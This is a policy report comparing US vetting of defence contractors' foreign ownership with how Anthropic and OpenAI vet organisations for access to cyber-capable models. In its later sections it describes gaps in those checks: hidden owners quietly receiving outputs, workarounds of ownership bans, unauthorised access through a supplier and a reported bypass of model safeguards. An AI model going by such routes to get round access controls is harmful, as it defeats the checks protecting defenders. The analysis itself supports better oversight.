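The costs of this vetting are almost as hard to measure as its benefits. The government pays officials to review companies. Companies pay for security staff and secure systems, and those with foreign owners may also pay for outside directors, lawyers, separate networks and audits. Some contracts and investments never happen because of the paperwork or the delay. The best recent figures cover only the government's own spending.

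In May 2026 the Defense Department proposed extending ownership reviews to most of its large unclassified contracts, which would increase DCSA's caseload about twentyfold. The proposal includes a rare official estimate of the cost of vetting companies in bulk, but the estimate leaves out most of that cost.

### What the government spends

DCSA spent $163.2 million on industrial security in the 2025 financial year, up from $102.8 million in 2023, according to GAO. Its industrial security staff grew from 394 to 479 over the same period. Officials attributed the spending increase partly to the new posts and partly to early work on replacing the agency's online filing system.

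The 2025 spending averages about $13,000 for each of the roughly 12,500 cleared facilities. That figure includes software that should last for years but excludes training and background investigations of individuals. DCSA's separate budget for vetting people was about $1.2 billion to $1.3 billion a year in the years before 2023, and it also covers government employees.

This money doesn't pay for all the required inspections. In 2023 DCSA told the Defense Department that it had the resources to give only 25 to 30 per cent of cleared companies the oversight the rules require. It had 294 field staff, and its preferred solution was to add 436 inspectors, cybersecurity specialists and managers over several years. DCSA spent an average of about $260,000 per employee that year, including contracts and software, so the new staff might have cost roughly $114 million a year, more than doubling the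 budget.

The department had not approved any version of the request by September 2025. Its officials told GAO that the requests lacked data and showed little connection to policy requirements.

### What companies spend on security

The cost section of ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) covers only spending by government agencies, not by contractors. ISOO warns that the agency figures vary too much from year to year to support reliable conclusions. Agencies reported spending $1.5 billion on clearance investigations in 2021, about $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024. ISOO could not tell whether their spending had changed that much or they had counted it differently.

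The government estimates contractors' costs through a survey. DCSA's 2020 *Supporting Statement* for the survey describes an annual questionnaire for about 1,150 randomly chosen facilities. Each facility's security officer has two weeks to complete it, and DCSA expects it to take 30 minutes. The Defense Department uses the answers to estimate a total for the whole industry.

That total would still miss the many "access elsewhere" companies, because the survey covers only facilities that store classified information. An earlier document, the Department of Defense's *Supporting Statement B*, counted 3,888 such facilities. The costs of the "access elsewhere" companies would be the most useful for an AI developer to know.

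These companies probably spend less on equipment. According to the minutes of the industrial security advisory committee, NISPPAC (2026), small contractors and universities can do Secret and Top Secret work on a service provider's systems, so they don't have to build expensive facilities. But they still need the three security officials, the annual self-inspection and the reports to DCSA.

In small firms, people with other duties often do this work. A DCSA employee told GAO that one company owner, who was also the facility security officer, had said, "I don't have time for this. I'm an engineer." The time such an owner spends on security leaves less for the firm's paying work, even if the accounts never record it as a security cost.

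### What foreign ownership adds

A mitigation agreement is a heavier financial burden for small companies than for large ones. If the British-owned testing firm paid each of its three outside directors $50,000 a year (an invented figure), it would spend $150,000 a year, or $3,750 for each of its forty employees. A company with 4,000 employees would spend $37.50 per employee on the same three directors. Legal work and separate email servers also cost small companies more per employee.

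Some of the cost comes from investment that a company never receives. Latham & Watkins' *DOD Proposes Rule Requiring Ownership and Control Disclosures* (2026) advises defence start-ups to consider foreign influence whenever they raise money, and to ask lawyers whether an investor might bring burdensome restrictions. The law firm sells this kind of advice and doesn't estimate what the restrictions cost. But a start-up that follows the advice may turn down a harmless foreign fund, and no official survey will count that lost investment.

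### How long companies wait

DCSA aims to vet a company for a clearance within 120 days, according to Latham & Watkins, but no law requires it to. It is hard to tell from that goal how long companies actually wait. ISOO mentions a backlog in vetting companies during the 2024 fiscal year but doesn't give its size.

Industry representatives told GAO that DCSA can take a year to approve a change such as new ownership, and that its online system accepts only one change at a time. If the testing firm got a new owner, chief executive and address in the same year, it might have to wait for approval of one change before filing the next. A year is not an average, and the representatives had a reason to mention the worst cases.

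Better data exist on how long individual clearances take. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Process a Security Clearance* (2025) reports that a Top Secret clearance took between 239 and 249 days, and that the time for a Secret clearance rose from 140 to 168 days. These delays affect companies too, because a company can't get a final clearance until its three required security officials have theirs. If the testing firm's founder had never held a Top Secret clearance, the founder's investigation alone could take twice as long as DCSA's goal for clearing the company. In March 2026 an industry member of NISPPAC complained that decisions on individuals were getting slower.

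The wait is hardest on new applicants. A company that already has a clearance can usually keep working while it negotiates a mitigation agreement, but a new applicant without an interim clearance has to wait. It may have to pay specialists for months before they can start the work it hired them for, and a small firm is less likely to have other projects for them in the meantime.

### A proposal to review twenty times as many companies

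Section 847 of the defence authorisation act for 2020, passed in 2019, extended ownership checks beyond classified work and left the Defense Department to write the detailed contract rules. Congress later set a deadline of 1 July 2021, according to SmallGovCon's *Proposed Updates to DFARS Regarding Foreign Ownership, Control, or Influence*. The department published its proposal on 7 May 2026, nearly five years late.

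The proposal's text in the Federal Register (2026) explains that foreign adversaries have used stakes in uncleared companies to get sensitive but unclassified information and technology. The new rule would cover most defence contracts and subcontracts worth more than $5 million. A company bidding for one would go through these steps:

1. The company files an SF 328 in DCSA's online system, with contact details for any foreign beneficial owners. By making an offer, it confirms that the information is current, accurate and complete.
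2. DCSA assesses the company's ownership.
3. The office that needs the work decides, with DCSA's advice, whether the ownership creates a risk and whether the company could reduce it.
4. If so, the company agrees to protective measures when it wins the contract and puts them in place within 90 calendar days.

A contracting officer could not award, modify or extend a covered contract unless DCSA's system listed the company as eligible. The company would also have to keep its filing up to date. It would have three business days to report a change that might put it under FOCI, and ten business days to start on a plan after DCSA notified it of a risk.

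Commercial products and services would be exempt unless a senior official decided that a contract posed a national security risk because of sensitive data, systems or processes. The Defense Department has not yet said who that official would be. The exemption matters to the testing firm, which might sell the department the same service it sells to banks. Latham & Watkins gives cybersecurity as an example of work that could lose the exemption.

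The law firm's comparison shows how the new reviews would differ from those for clearances:

| | Review for a clearance | Review under the proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| DCSA's cases each year | About 2,000 | About 41,000, including the clearance cases |
| Time for DCSA's review | A goal of 120 days | 25 working days |
| What the review covers | The whole company | The company's ownership in relation to each contract |
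| Protective measures for a company under FOCI | Mandatory | The government may decide that it needs none |

Even the faster review would take five weeks, which is more than twice as long as Anthropic's target for its middle level of access.

### Could DCSA handle the cases?

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) also reports that DCSA is preparing for more than 40,000 cases a year. About 39,000 of the 41,000 would be new, or roughly 156 every working day. If each took the full 25 days, DCSA would have about 3,900 of them open at any time, nearly twice as many as it now handles in a year.

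DCSA had 132 people in industrial security operations at its headquarters in 2025. Even if they all only reviewed ownership, each would need to finish about 310 cases a year, more than one every working day. They couldn't read a venture fund's partnership agreement, question its managers and negotiate protective measures at that speed.

Most cases should be much simpler, however. A company owned by two Americans, with no foreign customers or lenders, may need only a quick check against other records. According to Crowell & Moring's *Proposed DFARS Rule Could Require Disclosures and Mitigation Related to Foreign Ownership*, DCSA has said it is ready for the new filings and has a plan to avoid delaying contracts. The plan could work if software handles the simple cases, freeing staff for the hard ones.

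Users told GAO that DCSA's current software is slow and often unavailable, and sometimes fails to save their work. DCSA plans to spend about $163 million on a replacement. Officials expected the first part, which is for the new ownership reviews, to start operating in early 2026, but the last part isn't due until fiscal year 2028. GAO found that DCSA had begun building the first part before asking users for feedback.

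### How many companies would the rule affect?

The Defense Department estimates that the rule could affect 37,740 companies, of which 21,511, or 57 per cent, are small businesses. It began with contract records, which show that an average of 3,774 companies a year won awards above $5 million in the 2022 to 2024 financial years, leaving out purely commercial purchases. It then assumed two bidders for every winner and five subcontractors for every bidder:

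3,774 × 2 × 5 = 37,740

This calculation counts the subcontractors but not the 7,548 bidders, which would bring the total to 45,288. The department also assumed that every subcontractor would have a subcontract big enough for the rule to apply, and that no company would work for more than one bidder. Both assumptions probably make the estimate too high, perhaps by much more than omitting the bidders makes it too low.

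The share of small businesses is also uncertain. The department found that 57 per cent of the winning companies were small and applied the same percentage to their subcontractors, which may well be smaller on average. If the assumptions are roughly right, the estimate is good enough to show that the rule would affect tens of thousands of companies, but not to plan DCSA's staffing.

### Why the paperwork figures leave out most of the cost

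The proposal cites existing paperwork cost estimates of $7,352,560 for the SF 328 and $712,281 for DCSA's filing system. Both come from earlier approvals of forms that cleared companies already use, and the proposal doesn't state how many companies either estimate covers. Dividing their sum by 37,740 companies, which gives about $214 each, therefore wouldn't produce a meaningful cost per company.

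The department did calculate one new cost. It expects 7,548 bidders to each make two offers a year and spend 10 minutes per offer checking that their information is still correct. At $66.23 an hour, this comes to $168,534 a year in total, or about $11 per offer.

Ten minutes may be enough for a company with two American owners. When the Cayman fund still owned 30 per cent of the testing firm, the firm would have had to ask the fund whether any of its investors had changed. If the fund took a week to reply, or refused, the firm could not honestly confirm that its filing was complete. Consulting a lawyer for an hour would cost far more than $11.

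The proposal also excludes the cost of protective measures as outside its scope. This cost could be the largest expense for a company under FOCI. Latham & Watkins suggest that the measures for a wholly foreign-owned company doing unclassified work might include independent American directors, a cybersecurity plan and annual audits.

Higher contract prices could add more cost than the paperwork. The rule would cover up to $200 billion of purchases that don't currently need an ownership review, according to the same law firm. If contractors raised their prices on all of these by 0.1 per cent to cover legal fees and delays, the government would pay $200 million more, about 25 times the two paperwork figures combined.

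The rule may still be worth its cost. If it stopped one hostile owner from stealing the design of an important weapon, it might save far more than $200 million. But the department can't weigh the benefit against the cost if the only cost it counts is the time companies spend on forms.

### What industry said

The most detailed response came from the Council of Defense and Space Industry Associations (CODSIA, 2026), which represents eight trade associations. It supports ownership reviews for sensitive unclassified work but thinks the proposal would delay contracts and discourage companies from competing for them. Its members would have to pay for compliance, so it has an interest in stressing the burden. It doesn't estimate the cost in dollars, but several of its objections are about how the rule would work and don't depend on the total cost.

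A company could lose a contract, or an extension of one it was already performing well, because DCSA had not finished its review. CODSIA wants contracts to go ahead if the company filed on time and DCSA has found no risk that can't be reduced. It also suggests giving the likely winner of a contract a grace period, such as 30 days, to resolve any remaining problems. These changes would protect honest companies from a slow agency, but would also let a company with a dangerous owner start work before anyone had found the danger. The government already takes a similar risk with interim clearances.

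CODSIA considers the deadlines for companies, ten days to start a mitigation plan and 90 days to carry it out, unrealistic in complicated cases. A company may need the consent of its parent, investors and lenders before changing its board. CODSIA would let DCSA set a schedule for each case according to the risk. That seems sensible for a change to investors' voting rights, though a company could probably block a foreign owner's access to its files within days.

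The main contractor would have to make sure that every subcontractor with more than $5 million of work was eligible, but it can't see a subcontractor's ownership filing or make that subcontractor's investors change their rights. CODSIA wants main contractors to be able to rely on what subcontractors tell them unless they know it is false.

Many small engineering and consulting firms have no security staff and have never filled in an SF 328. CODSIA asks for templates, a help desk and time to prepare. It also wants the department to confirm that the $5 million threshold applies to a single contract or subcontract. If the department instead added up all of a company's defence work, a firm with six $1 million contracts would need a review.

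**Confidentiality.** According to CODSIA's members, some agencies have asked bidders to send SF 328s directly to them. The forms can reveal who a company's investors are and what rights they have, so CODSIA wants only DCSA to receive them. It also warns that sending foreign investors' contact details to the American government may conflict with EU privacy laws.

The Professional Services Council (PSC) raised similar concerns about delays and barriers to subcontractors in separate comments. PSC is a member of CODSIA, so its comments are not independent support.

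The rules on subcontractors could hurt small firms, even those with no foreign owners. A main contractor with a bid due next month has good reason to choose a subcontractor that DCSA's system already lists as eligible. A new firm might be cheaper or better but still lose the work because nobody has reviewed it yet. The larger companies that already hold clearances would then face less competition.

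CODSIA recommends a trial before the rule takes full effect, to test DCSA's speed, the filing system and the treatment of subcontractors. DCSA could also use the trial to replace some of the department's assumptions with data on how many companies have no foreign ties, how long difficult cases take, and how much companies spend on lawyers and protective measures.

Public comment on the Department of Defense's *Mitigating Risks Related to Foreign Ownership, Control, or Influence* (2026) closed on 6 July. In late July, the official record still listed it as a proposed rule, with 37 comments and no effective date. In *Proposed Rule Issued to Implement Expanded FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements* (2026), published in May, the law firm Covington expected a final rule before the end of the year.

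## How do AI developers vet organisations now?

Anthropic and OpenAI check that an applicant is a real organisation, that it does security work and that it protects its accounts. Neither company's published list of what to submit mentions the applicant's owners. Anthropic bars organisations controlled by owners in China and other places where it doesn't sell its products, but it hasn't explained how it finds out who controls a customer.

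Both programmes are new and changing quickly. OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and later planned to extend it to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. On 6 October Anthropic replaced the single access level in its Cyber Verification Program with three, and by December it had rewritten the application instructions.

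### Choosing partners for Project Glasswing

Anthropic chose the first users of its Mythos models largely by how much damage an attack on their software could do. In June it added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The new partners came from more than 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

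Picking organisations by hand works for a few hundred prominent ones, because nobody doubts who they are, but it is little help in vetting a forty-person testing firm. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would need such tools, far too many to choose this way.

### Anthropic's three levels of access

The Cyber Verification Program is for everyone else. Anthropic set these terms in the version of its help page that was online on 2 December:

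| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Typical work | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming reported flaws | Authorised penetration testing and writing exploits | Authorised testing of critical systems, such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques |
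| Evidence | Identity or business verification and a description of the work | The same, plus proof of testing experience | Proof of authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access doesn't allow |
| Security controls the organisation attests to | Multi-factor authentication; API keys replaced at least every seven days | Phishing-resistant authentication, weekly key replacement, company accounts and devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, background checks | The same, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
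| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews now take longer | None |

Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides a password. From 15 December, Defense Access will also require phishing-resistant authentication and will no longer allow long-lived API keys. An API key is a code that lets a program use the model, so anyone who copies one can use the model too.

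Specialized Access has no target review time because Anthropic reviews applications jointly with the US government. Anthropic doesn't describe what the government checks. Officials could consult intelligence records, as DCSA does for contractors, but applicants can't know whether they do. An organisation that applies for either of the upper levels gets a lower one while it waits, if it qualifies.

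Applicants for Red Team Access need different evidence depending on what they are. An established testing firm needs only one of these, in its own name:

- a recent public credit for finding a software flaw
- authority to assign official numbers to newly found flaws
- full membership of FIRST, an international association of security teams
- a recognised testing accreditation

A smaller firm with none of them must show that it registered as a business at least a year ago and publicly offers testing services. It must also have at least two testers with recognised certifications, and provide a recent client reference, contract or test report with the confidential parts removed.

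A company's in-house testing team must provide proof of a wider security programme, such as a current security certificate or a bug bounty scheme that has paid outsiders to report flaws for at least a year. It must also name its leader, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and show its competence through certifications, published work or a redacted report. Government testing teams face similar requirements but don't have to prove they have a wider programme.

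Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry. It warns that a LinkedIn profile or screenshot usually isn't enough, and that meeting the listed requirements doesn't guarantee approval.

The testing firm from earlier sections could probably assemble this evidence in an afternoon. All of it would still be valid the day after a foreign fund bought 60 per cent of the shares, because the testers, certificates and past clients would be the same. The evidence works well for exposing a newly created fake firm, but much less well for detecting a hostile buyer who acquires a real one.

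### What Anthropic can enforce itself

Anthropic's software enforces some of the conditions. For customers who use the model through the developer console, every administrator counts towards the limit of 75 or 25 users. If an organisation exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until it removes someone. The console also requires customers at the two upper levels to turn off API keys.

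Anthropic relies on the customer's own statements for other conditions, at least when the customer applies. It can't tell from a login whether an employer ran a background check, or whether the person using an approved laptop is the one the employer checked. Customers may add users later without a new application, but at the upper two levels they may add only members of the team named in the original application.

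Some uses are off limits at every level, including extortion, election interference, attacks that overwhelm a service with traffic, and the mass destruction of data. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it finds violations in the usage records it keeps. Customers already exempt from its data retention rules can stay exempt for internal work, which leaves Anthropic with fewer records to examine.

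### Permission to work for clients

Approval normally covers only security work on an organisation's own systems. The testing firm works on its clients' systems, so it would need a second approval to offer a "managed service". Its own staff would have to operate the model and review the results, and clients could receive only the finished report. Anthropic aims to decide these applications in about a week.

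Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains the reasoning behind this. Anthropic considers direct access the riskiest arrangement because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards harm. Someone who receives only a suggested repair for a flaw has much less opportunity to do that. For the same reason, Anthropic lets large customers use Mythos to scan their own code through a product called Claude Security, but they cannot give the model other instructions.

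Anthropic can therefore help many defenders without vetting them as closely as it would vet a professional attack team. But limiting what clients receive doesn't stop the testing firm's majority owner from getting the model's full output through the firm's managers.

### The eligibility factors Anthropic removed

Anthropic used to explain more about how it judged an organisation's circumstances. Besides diversion, compulsion and the ultimate customer, its online list of eligibility factors on 24 October covered the legal and regulatory environment, whether the organisation's main business is defensive work, whether Anthropic can confirm the organisation's identity and activities, and the level of access requested. Anthropic also took more care with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

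Of the risks Anthropic lists, the two closest to a test of foreign influence are that someone could divert the capabilities and that access "could be compelled". Diversion could mean that an employee secretly passes the model's output to a parent company. Compulsion could mean that a government orders the company to hand over its access, even if everyone there objects. Either could happen through an owner, although Anthropic didn't mention owners.

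By 2 December Anthropic had removed the list from the page. The newer page gives much more detail about certificates and accreditations but doesn't mention diversion or compulsion. Anthropic may still weigh these risks privately. If so, an honest firm with a foreign investor now has less warning that the investor might count against it, and can't tell which documents would help.

In October, Anthropic planned to move existing Glasswing members to Specialized Access, the highest level, without a new approval for the models available then. A partner that Anthropic chose because its software was important could therefore get this access without completing the new application.

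### The ban on owners in unsupported regions

Since September 2025, Anthropic has prohibited organisations from using its products if their ownership puts them under control from places where those products aren't available, wherever the organisations themselves operate (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). The rule covers any organisation more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies with headquarters in those places. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba could be among those affected.

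Anthropic already refused customers in these regions, but some were using its services through subsidiaries elsewhere. It gave three main reasons for closing that route:

- The law in countries such as China can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever the staff of a foreign subsidiary want.
- The companies could use Anthropic's models to build products that end up serving hostile armed forces.
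- They could train competing models on the output of Anthropic's, a technique known as distillation.

The first reason supports a rule about ownership as well as location, because a subsidiary in Singapore may obey Singapore's laws and still answer to directors whom another country's government can threaten.

The 50 per cent figure is only one example of control, so the ban could also cover a smaller stake if a shareholder agreement gave its holder the right to appoint most of the directors. But Anthropic would have to know about the agreement to enforce the ban.

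Indirect ownership is also ambiguous. If a Chinese company owned 51 per cent of a Singapore holding company, which owned 60 per cent of the testing firm, the Chinese company would have an economic share of about 31 per cent (51 per cent of 60 per cent) but would control the firm's majority shareholder. Anthropic doesn't explain in its announcement how to count such a chain, although the broader wording about control would probably cover it.

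The rule leaves most foreign owners alone. A French or Canadian company could own the whole testing firm without breaking it.

### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

OpenAI now calls its programme Daybreak Access and divides it into two tiers. OpenAI describes Daybreak Blue as the starting point for most security teams, because it reduces refusals for defensive work such as analysing malicious software. Daybreak Red covers penetration testing and exploit writing, and includes models built for security work. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and need a paid account, an identity check and a physical security key. The newest specialist model, GPT‑6 Cyber, requires separate approval in addition to Red access.

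OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* sets out the steps for an organisation:

1. It fills in a form about itself and the work it plans to do.
2. Persona, an identity verification company, emails the organisation's contact to complete a "Know Your Business" check.
3. OpenAI carries out its own eligibility and suitability checks.
4. OpenAI decides whether the organisation can have Blue, Red or both.

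OpenAI weighs identity, risk, the intended use and whether the applicant could strengthen the wider security community. A large contract doesn't guarantee access. OpenAI doesn't publish how it weighs these factors, and neither its overview nor its onboarding guide gives a target decision time.

The participant terms that OpenAI had online in August rely heavily on the applicant's promises. The customer warrants that everything on the form is true and must tell OpenAI in writing about any material change. A false answer or an unreported change is a material breach of contract. The person who submits the form also certifies that the answers are correct to the best of their knowledge after careful inquiry, much as a defence contractor's official does on the SF 328.

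Customers may give access only to their own staff who need it, and can't share or sell it without OpenAI's written consent. They must report suspected misuse immediately. If someone uses the access in breach of the terms and a third party makes a claim against OpenAI, the customer must cover the cost, without the usual limits on its liability.

That last promise should make an established company careful, because it has money to lose, but a shell company with no money could sign it without much worry.

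The duty to report changes also depends on which questions were on the form. If the testing firm had never told OpenAI who owned it, selling 60 per cent of the shares wouldn't necessarily make any of its answers untrue. OpenAI could ask for more information at any time, but it would need a reason to think of asking.

The terms do forbid helping "sanctioned entities", meaning people and organisations under government sanctions. This could catch some dangerous owners, but it wouldn't catch an investor that no government has sanctioned, or a sanctioned one that hides behind an unsanctioned company.

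Like Anthropic, OpenAI limits ordinary approval to internal work. Its onboarding guide excludes security services a company offers to others, so the testing firm would need to use a separate partner programme for its client work.

### Separate terms for governments

The first question on OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* is whether the applicant is a government body or is directly supporting one. Applicants approved for the government version must use it for authorised defensive work on a government mission, a government system or infrastructure that a government has confirmed as protected. They can't use it for offensive operations or general corporate security. A contractor may use it only for the approved government work, even if the same staff also protect the contractor's own network.

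The two developers therefore approach state customers differently. OpenAI gives them a separate arrangement with a narrow purpose. Anthropic sets evidence requirements for government testing teams, but in October it also warned that it took more care with organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police.

Other developers may be moving the same way. In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described leading AI companies as converging on selective access, with OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes as its examples. Google takes part in Anthropic's programme. CyberScoop listed it among the first Glasswing partners, and customers can use Claude through Google's cloud once Anthropic has approved them. Neither role shows how Google screens customers for its own models.

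### Does anyone check who owns the applicant?

Published instructions show what applicants have to provide, but not everything the developers look up for themselves. On ownership, the public record is thin for both companies:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Rule about owners | Bars control from unsupported regions, including ownership above 50 per cent | None in the programme's terms, apart from the ban on helping sanctioned entities |
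| Company details it lists | Legal name, address and registration number | Legal name, address, official documents and, if requested, a tax or registration number |
| Question about owners | None in the published instructions | None in the published instructions |
| Independent check of owners | Not public | Not public |
| Duty to report a new owner | None in the help page | Only if the sale makes an answer on the form materially out of date |

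Anthropic's programme terms, which applicants accept in its online portal, may include duties that aren't on the help page. OpenAI's terms allow its reviewers to request more information, so they may ask about owners after reading an application.

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that the company also uses Persona and collects only what it needs to confirm identity. This protects applicants' privacy. But while a registration number proves that a company exists, it can lead to the owners only if the country's register records them.

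OpenAI's general business check, described in *API Organization Verification*, is slightly broader. OpenAI may compare an applicant's details with official registration or tax records and carry out "compliance or risk screening". That phrase could include searching sanctions lists for the owners' names, or it could mean searching only for the company's name.

Persona's *Know Your Business (KYB)* advertises a service that collects information from a business and its ultimate beneficial owners. Neither developer has disclosed whether it buys this service from Persona. A developer that does may already know the owners of every company it approves. Without the service, Anthropic could be enforcing its ownership ban mainly through tips, news reports and suspicious patterns of use.

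### When access reached the wrong people

In the best-documented failure, a small group of unauthorised users got into Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April, soon after the company announced it. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group reportedly used the model regularly but not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. Better vetting of customers and their owners could not have prevented this, because the group got in through one of Anthropic's own suppliers.

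In June the White House asked Anthropic to revoke Mythos access for one of Anthropic's chosen partners, the South Korean phone company SK Telecom, and Anthropic did so immediately, according to people who spoke to WIRED for *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic’s Mythos Controversy*. SK Telecom had invested in Anthropic, including $100 million in 2023. The request shows that officials and a developer can disagree about an organisation the developer knows well, but it doesn't prove that SK Telecom misused the model.

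On 12 June the government went further and ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals away from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of the same model with stronger safeguards. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that officials acted partly because they suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. The report relies on one unnamed source, and nobody has publicly confirmed the suspicion. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a different but compatible reason, which is that the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

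Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, including its American customers, because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Nationality is much simpler to check than beneficial ownership, since most people have a document that shows it.

The order would have been awkward for those customers in any case. A testing firm with American owners and a few foreign testers, for example, would have had to divide its staff immediately. More than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift the order. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg Government (*Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026) that security companies depend on staff from around the world. She warned that a blunt restriction could split their teams and push people towards less visible workarounds.

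The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to address officials' concern about foreign nationals. OpenAI had meanwhile released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers, at the government's request.

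In July, Financial Times sources said several Chinese companies, including the financial company Ant, had used workarounds to access Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, despite the ownership ban, according to The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026). The ban covered such companies and had been in force for ten months. Anthropic was preparing to close the gaps. Claude Code is a general product, so this doesn't show that the companies had privileged AI security access.

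Anthropic has since checked more people's identities, with uneven results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* reported in November that some users lost their accounts after showing a Chinese passport, while others kept theirs. One user passed a review on 31 October but lost access after a second on 12 November, the day an updated policy on location and ownership took effect. A passport is a poor test for that policy because it records citizenship, not where someone lives or who owns their employer. Anthropic had published no figures on checks or account closures by then, so outsiders couldn't tell how many banned companies it had found or how many legitimate users it had shut out.

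## Which parts of the clearance model would carry over to AI customers?

An AI developer can watch how a customer uses its model and switch off access within minutes, whereas nobody can take back a secret once a contractor's staff have read it. The developer still can't take back what the model has already produced.

The damage from a mistaken approval therefore depends on how quickly someone notices the mistake. Suppose the testing firm uses the model to find two unpatched software flaws a day (an invented figure), and one of its directors secretly passes them all to a hostile government. That government will have six flaws if the developer finds out after three days, and 180 if it takes 90 days. A developer that detects misuse quickly does not need to know as much about its customers in advance as DCSA needs to know about contractors.

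Long reviews are also more harmful for AI access than for facility clearances. Classified information stays safe while a company waits for a clearance, but a defender waiting for an AI model still has open flaws in its systems. If the defender would find two flaws a day with the model, a 120-day review, which is DCSA's target, would delay the discovery of 212 more flaws than a two-week review. Most of them might never hurt anyone, but attackers may be searching for the same flaws with other tools. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for giving defenders better access than attackers, warns that denying these capabilities to all defenders would itself create security risks. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* also argues for getting the tools to defenders quickly and widely, partly through trusted access programmes.

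However, monitoring can show the developer that someone asked for an exploit but not who reads it afterwards, which is what matters most for ownership. A penetration tester's requests look the same whether the results go only to the client or also to the tester's parent company. A careful foreign owner could therefore collect everything the testing firm produced without causing a single suspicious request.

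Anthropic also exempts some customers from data retention, and it plans to let others keep the data in cloud storage they control. For the most dangerous work, even fast detection may be too slow. If one exploit could shut down a power grid, detecting the misuse three days later would not prevent the outage.

Because a model can be switched off, there is less reason to investigate every customer exhaustively. But whoever grants access still needs to ask beforehand who could obtain the results and how much harm a single result could do.

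### Testing the model piece by piece

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to apply facility clearances or FOCI rules to AI customers. The two nearest proposals focus on identifying the customer, whereas a mitigation agreement also limits what an owner can do. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) would make companies that supply computing power identify their customers, as banks do. The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) covered cloud providers and defined a customer's beneficial owners as individuals who own at least 25 per cent of it or have substantial control over it.

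*Asymmetry by Design* comes closer, because it would have developers vet defenders more strictly as models become more capable. It ranks defenders by how securely they can use the tools and how much other people depend on them, so a foreign-owned water company could score well on both. The comparison below is therefore original, drawn from the two sets of rules, and nobody has tried it on real customers.

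| Part of the clearance model | Risk it addresses | Could a contract impose it? | What AI developers have now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsorship | The applicant has no real need for access | Yes, as a reference from a client | Anthropic accepts a client reference as part of the evidence from small testing firms |
| Ownership disclosure | A hidden owner can give the company orders | Yes | No published question about owners |
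| Named responsible officer | Nobody at the company has to answer for misuse | Yes | Anthropic asks for an officer's name for client work; OpenAI requires an authorised signatory |
| Exclusion of the parent company | The owner uses the model or gets its results | Yes, but a breach is hard to detect | Limits on who may use the model, with weaker limits on who may see the results |
| Approved outside directors | The owner overrules the people protecting the access | In theory | Nothing similar |
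| Change reports | An approved customer gets a dangerous new owner | Yes | OpenAI requires updates to answers on its form; Anthropic's help page has no such duty |
| Periodic inspection | The company becomes careless after approval | Yes, if the developer can find inspectors | Usage records and human review of flagged activity |
| Revocation | A company keeps its access after losing the developer's trust | Yes | Both developers can withdraw access |

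**Sponsorship** would be a poor entry requirement. A defence contractor needs a sponsor because the government decides who gets classified work. Many defenders have no customer who could play that role. For example, a volunteer who maintains free software used by thousands of companies may not have a contract with any of them. Requiring a sponsor would also favour firms with well-connected clients.

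Sponsorship is useful because it ties access to a particular job. For penetration testing, whoever has authority over the system is the natural person to confirm the job. Anthropic already requires in-house and government teams to confirm that such a person approves each test in advance. It could ask testing firms for the same confirmation and check a sample with their clients. That would show that the work is genuine, but not that the firm keeps the results confidential.

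**Ownership disclosure** would carry over most easily. OpenAI already makes customers guarantee their answers and report material changes, and both duties would apply if it added a question about owners to its form. The testing firm would have to name the British company when it applied and tell OpenAI if the British stake rose from 12 to 70 per cent. OpenAI would need someone to read the answers, but it wouldn't need a new legal mechanism. A dishonest company could still hide its owners, but once OpenAI had asked about them, doing so would break the company's contract.

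**A named responsible officer** would also be easy to require. Anthropic requires an owner or administrator of the customer's account to submit the application, but that person may be an IT employee with no authority over the business. For client work, Anthropic also wants to know whom to contact about security, which of the company's officers is signing off, and what position that officer holds. OpenAI's signatory must confirm that they have the authority to sign and have all internal approvals.

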